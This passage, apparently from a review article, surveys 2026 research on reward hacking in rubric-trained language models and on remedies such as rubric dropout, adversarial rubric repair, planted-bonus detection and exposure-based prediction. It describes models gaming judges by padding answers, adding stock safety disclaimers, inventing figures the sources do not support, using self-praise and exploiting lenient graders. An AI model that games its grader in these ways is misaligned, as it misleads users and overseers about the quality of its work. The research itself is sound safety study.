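The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric criteria, by weight, reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a certain format, while only 8.6% concern errors or unwanted content. A rubric writer can list ten facts that belong in an answer much more easily than every way the answer could mislead. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria on errors and unwanted content that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on criteria for safety disclaimers, which a stock sentence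 about seeing a doctor can often satisfy. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The HealthBench results support this explanation. HealthBench's rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on errors and unwanted content, and the trained model's overall rating on its questions fell by only 0.24. DR Tulu adds negative criteria during training, which addresses the same imbalance, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this approach.

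The "rubric-free" judging somewhat favored short answers, however. The judges had to rate conciseness and prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. Their scale for factual correctness counted false claims, so a longer answer could lose points even if the proportion of its claims that were false was no higher. The paper's analysis suggests this happened, because as the model met more of the "include this" criteria, its answers contained more false claims, but the proportion that were false hardly changed. No people compared the answers. A doctor with two minutes to read would probably agree with the judges, but a researcher looking for a thorough overview might not.

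A stronger training judge also reduced the fall in overall quality. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in science, the judges without rubrics preferred the answer from the model trained with the strong judge over the original model's only 37.6% of the time.

These results come mainly from a seven-billion-parameter model, with one run per setting. The model wrote single answers of up to 2,000 tokens and did not search, so the study doesn't show how often a research agent would exploit the same weaknesses. A long report gives a judge more text that might loosely fit a criterion, but a judge that also reads the agent's sources can check more of its claims. Evidence about the newest models is mostly anecdotal. For example, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets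 Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will value, which may differ from what the user wants.

### Rubric Dropout: hiding part of the rubric

A fixed rubric rewards the same trick at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), also from Scale AI, remove a random 30–50% of the criteria from the reward each time a question comes up. All attempts in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, and the program ignores the verdicts on the removed criteria, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

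Suppose one answer beats the group's average by four points because of a single criterion, and another beats it by four points because of four criteria worth one point each. If each criterion is independently dropped half the time, both answers still lead by two points on average. But the first answer loses its whole lead half the time, while the second does so only one time in 16. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a much less steady reward than a broad improvement.

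The team trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, to check the trained models' answers on other benchmarks. The table shows Claude's scores for the eight-billion-parameter model.

| | HealthBench-Hard, best | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, best | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
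| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, the model trained on full rubrics had fallen 21.5 points from its best score by step 600, while the model trained with half the criteria dropped had fallen 16.4. Stopping the full-rubric run at its best point would have given a score of 67.5, ten points above the dropout run's average late in training. Dropout is therefore most useful when a developer can't tell when to stop, and the self-internalization gap might be a better remedy where it works.

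Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates, because one can still reward a trick after the other is dropped. If two criteria reward the same thing and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and improved results at every model size. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none.

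Yang and colleagues also tested the opposite idea, giving more weight to the criteria on which attempts differ most. On HealthBench-Hard, this averaged 27.0 late in training, compared with 28.2 for the unchanged rubric. They suggest that the extra weight falls on the criteria the model is learning to exploit. DR Tulu's method for selecting which added criteria to keep also favours those with widely differing scores, but it continually replaces them.

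### RubricArmor: attacking the rubric before training

A developer can also look for a rubric's weaknesses before a model exploits them. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a method that repeats two steps for up to seven rounds:

1. A model writes a bad answer that should still get full marks. One judge confirms the full marks, and another confirms that the answer has a serious fault.
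2. A model rewrites the rubric to catch the fault. The new version replaces the old one only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

In one example, the original rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

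The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly from the question scored the better answer higher in 70.1% of pairs, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. Most of RubricArmor's gain depended on writing out the bad answers. When a model only described possible faults, the figure was 71.7%, perhaps because some of those faults were imaginary and the resulting changes to the rubrics penalized good answers. On one set of questions, the rubrics grew only from 4.4 criteria to 4.7, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

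Three small models trained on these rubrics scored higher than models trained with rival methods in 13 of 15 comparisons. The gains held when the tests corrected for length and formatting, so padding is unlikely to explain them. But the margins were sometimes small, and unlike Mahmoud and colleagues, the team did not track reward hacking during training.

In the cost formula, the method raises T because each rubric needs many model calls, but a developer pays for them only once. It closes only the gaps that the attacking model finds. For example, an answer could correctly place Paris in Europe but give the wrong population, and a rubric can't list every possible false statement about France. A general criterion against factual errors would cover them all, but the judge would need enough factual knowledge to detect them.

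### ImpossibleRubrics: when the right answer is that nobody knows

*ImpossibleRubrics*, by Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), contains 169 requests that can't be met honestly, each with a small set of documents and a statement of which claims the documents support. In one task, a user demands a single percentage for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents contain no prevention trials, so an honest answer would explain that they don't support any such number. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit for "0.0%", on the reasoning that the absence of trials meant the drug had no effect. Under this rubric, an answer claiming 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

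Qin and colleagues had 11 models write rubrics for 150 of these tasks. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote an answer to exploit it. An attack succeeded if the answer made a forbidden claim and scored at least as high as the honest one. The success rate ranged from 8% for rubrics by Claude Opus 5 itself to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 especially difficult tasks, the range was 36% to 98%. The team also wrote rubrics for these 45 tasks from the statements of allowed claims. No attack on those rubrics succeeded, so the judge could recognize an honest answer when the rubric described one.

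The exact success rates of the attacks are uncertain because they depend on how a model checks for forbidden claims. When the team changed only that check and kept one model's rubrics, the attacks and the scores the same, the success rate was 33%, 76% or 67%. The attacker also read the rubric, which an agent in training never does. RL can find the same weakness by trial and error, but only if some attempts happen to exploit it.

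This weakness matters for research agents whenever a client asks for a figure that no source provides. If the rubric requires a number, training rewards the agent for inventing one. Telling the rubric writers to guard against unsupported claims did not solve the problem, so a developer would probably have to check what the evidence supports before writing the criteria.

### Detecting the start of hacking

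If prevention fails, a developer needs to notice quickly. Researchers have trouble testing detection methods on real training runs, because nobody knows exactly when the hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting a known fault. Their reward was

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b

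where b is 1 if an answer shows a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a special format. The team could then see when the total reward pulled away from the ordinary score.

Qwen3-4B exploited the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. The model began exploiting a feature sooner if its good answers already tended to include that feature. Early on, self-praise was more common in poor answers, and the model took over 450 steps to exploit it in each subject. On HealthBench, for example, ordinary rubric training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

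The team then built an agent that reads training logs, compares early answers with late ones, and searches for the step where a suspicious pattern begins to spread. Without information about the bonus, it found the start of the hacking in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Monitors that read one step's records at a time missed three of the six, because an answer full of blessings may just look polite on its own. A planted bonus for one feature is probably easier to spot than the mixture of errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found. The agent also reports the problem without fixing it.

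### Predicting which loophole comes first

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), by Lyu, Zhao and Qin, tries to predict before training starts which tricks a model will learn. A model can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces the trick by chance and the judge rewards it. Exposure, the paper's measure, is the rate at which the model produces the trick multiplied by the rate at which the judge rewards it. Suppose each training step has 256 attempts. If 2% of them show pattern A and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, pattern A earns about 3.1 rewards per step. If 1% show pattern B and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, pattern B earns about 2.3. The model should therefore exploit A first, even though the judge is more likely to accept B when it appears.

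The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using language models as judges to compare its answers with the known ones. Some judges accepted a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution. In the 12 main runs where the model exploited a pattern, the pattern it exploited first always had the highest exposure. Ranking patterns by the judge's error rate alone identified that pattern in six runs, and ranking them by the model's habits alone did so in two.

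Exploitation occurred in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. GRPO's advantage formula explains the difference. A trick gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only success in a group of eight, but only +0.58 if it is one of six successes.

A developer could use this method to decide which faults in a judge to fix first, but only within narrow limits. The model hardly ever produced the patterns naturally, so the team put them into its earlier training. Without them, no exploitation appeared in 300 steps. The method predicts only the first trick, and in several runs another one later replaced it. The problems also had known answers, whereas nobody can list in advance all the vague or padded passages that a judge might accept in a research report.

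### TASTE: how well models judge research

All these remedies still need a model that can recognize good work. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested this ability on proposals for AI safety research, where no answer key exists. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

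At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53% of the time, little better than chance. After discussion, the judgements of researchers who felt strongly confident matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time. The final test has 92 pairs in which the scores differed by at least two points, and the estimated human agreement on these is 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice on 60% of the pairs. Others scored as low as 41%, and nearly all were within the range that random guessing could produce. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval came much closer to matching its experts' judgments, but those experts judged finished work, while judging a research proposal requires predicting whether an idea will succeed.

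Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it matched the researchers on only about four of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Eighteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but GRPO depends on this kind of judgement because it compares attempts at the same task.

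The researchers' choices are an imperfect standard. According to the schedule that Baig and colleagues describe, the researchers spent about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, while a GDPval comparison took more than an hour. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More thinking did help Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting. With 92 pairs, each model's score is also uncertain by about ten points in either direction.

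Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of agents, but both scored near chance on TASTE. If a developer used a judge at that level to train an agent to write research proposals, better proposals would earn about the same reward on average as worse ones. The agent would instead learn to satisfy the judge's other preferences, such as for wording that closely matches the question.
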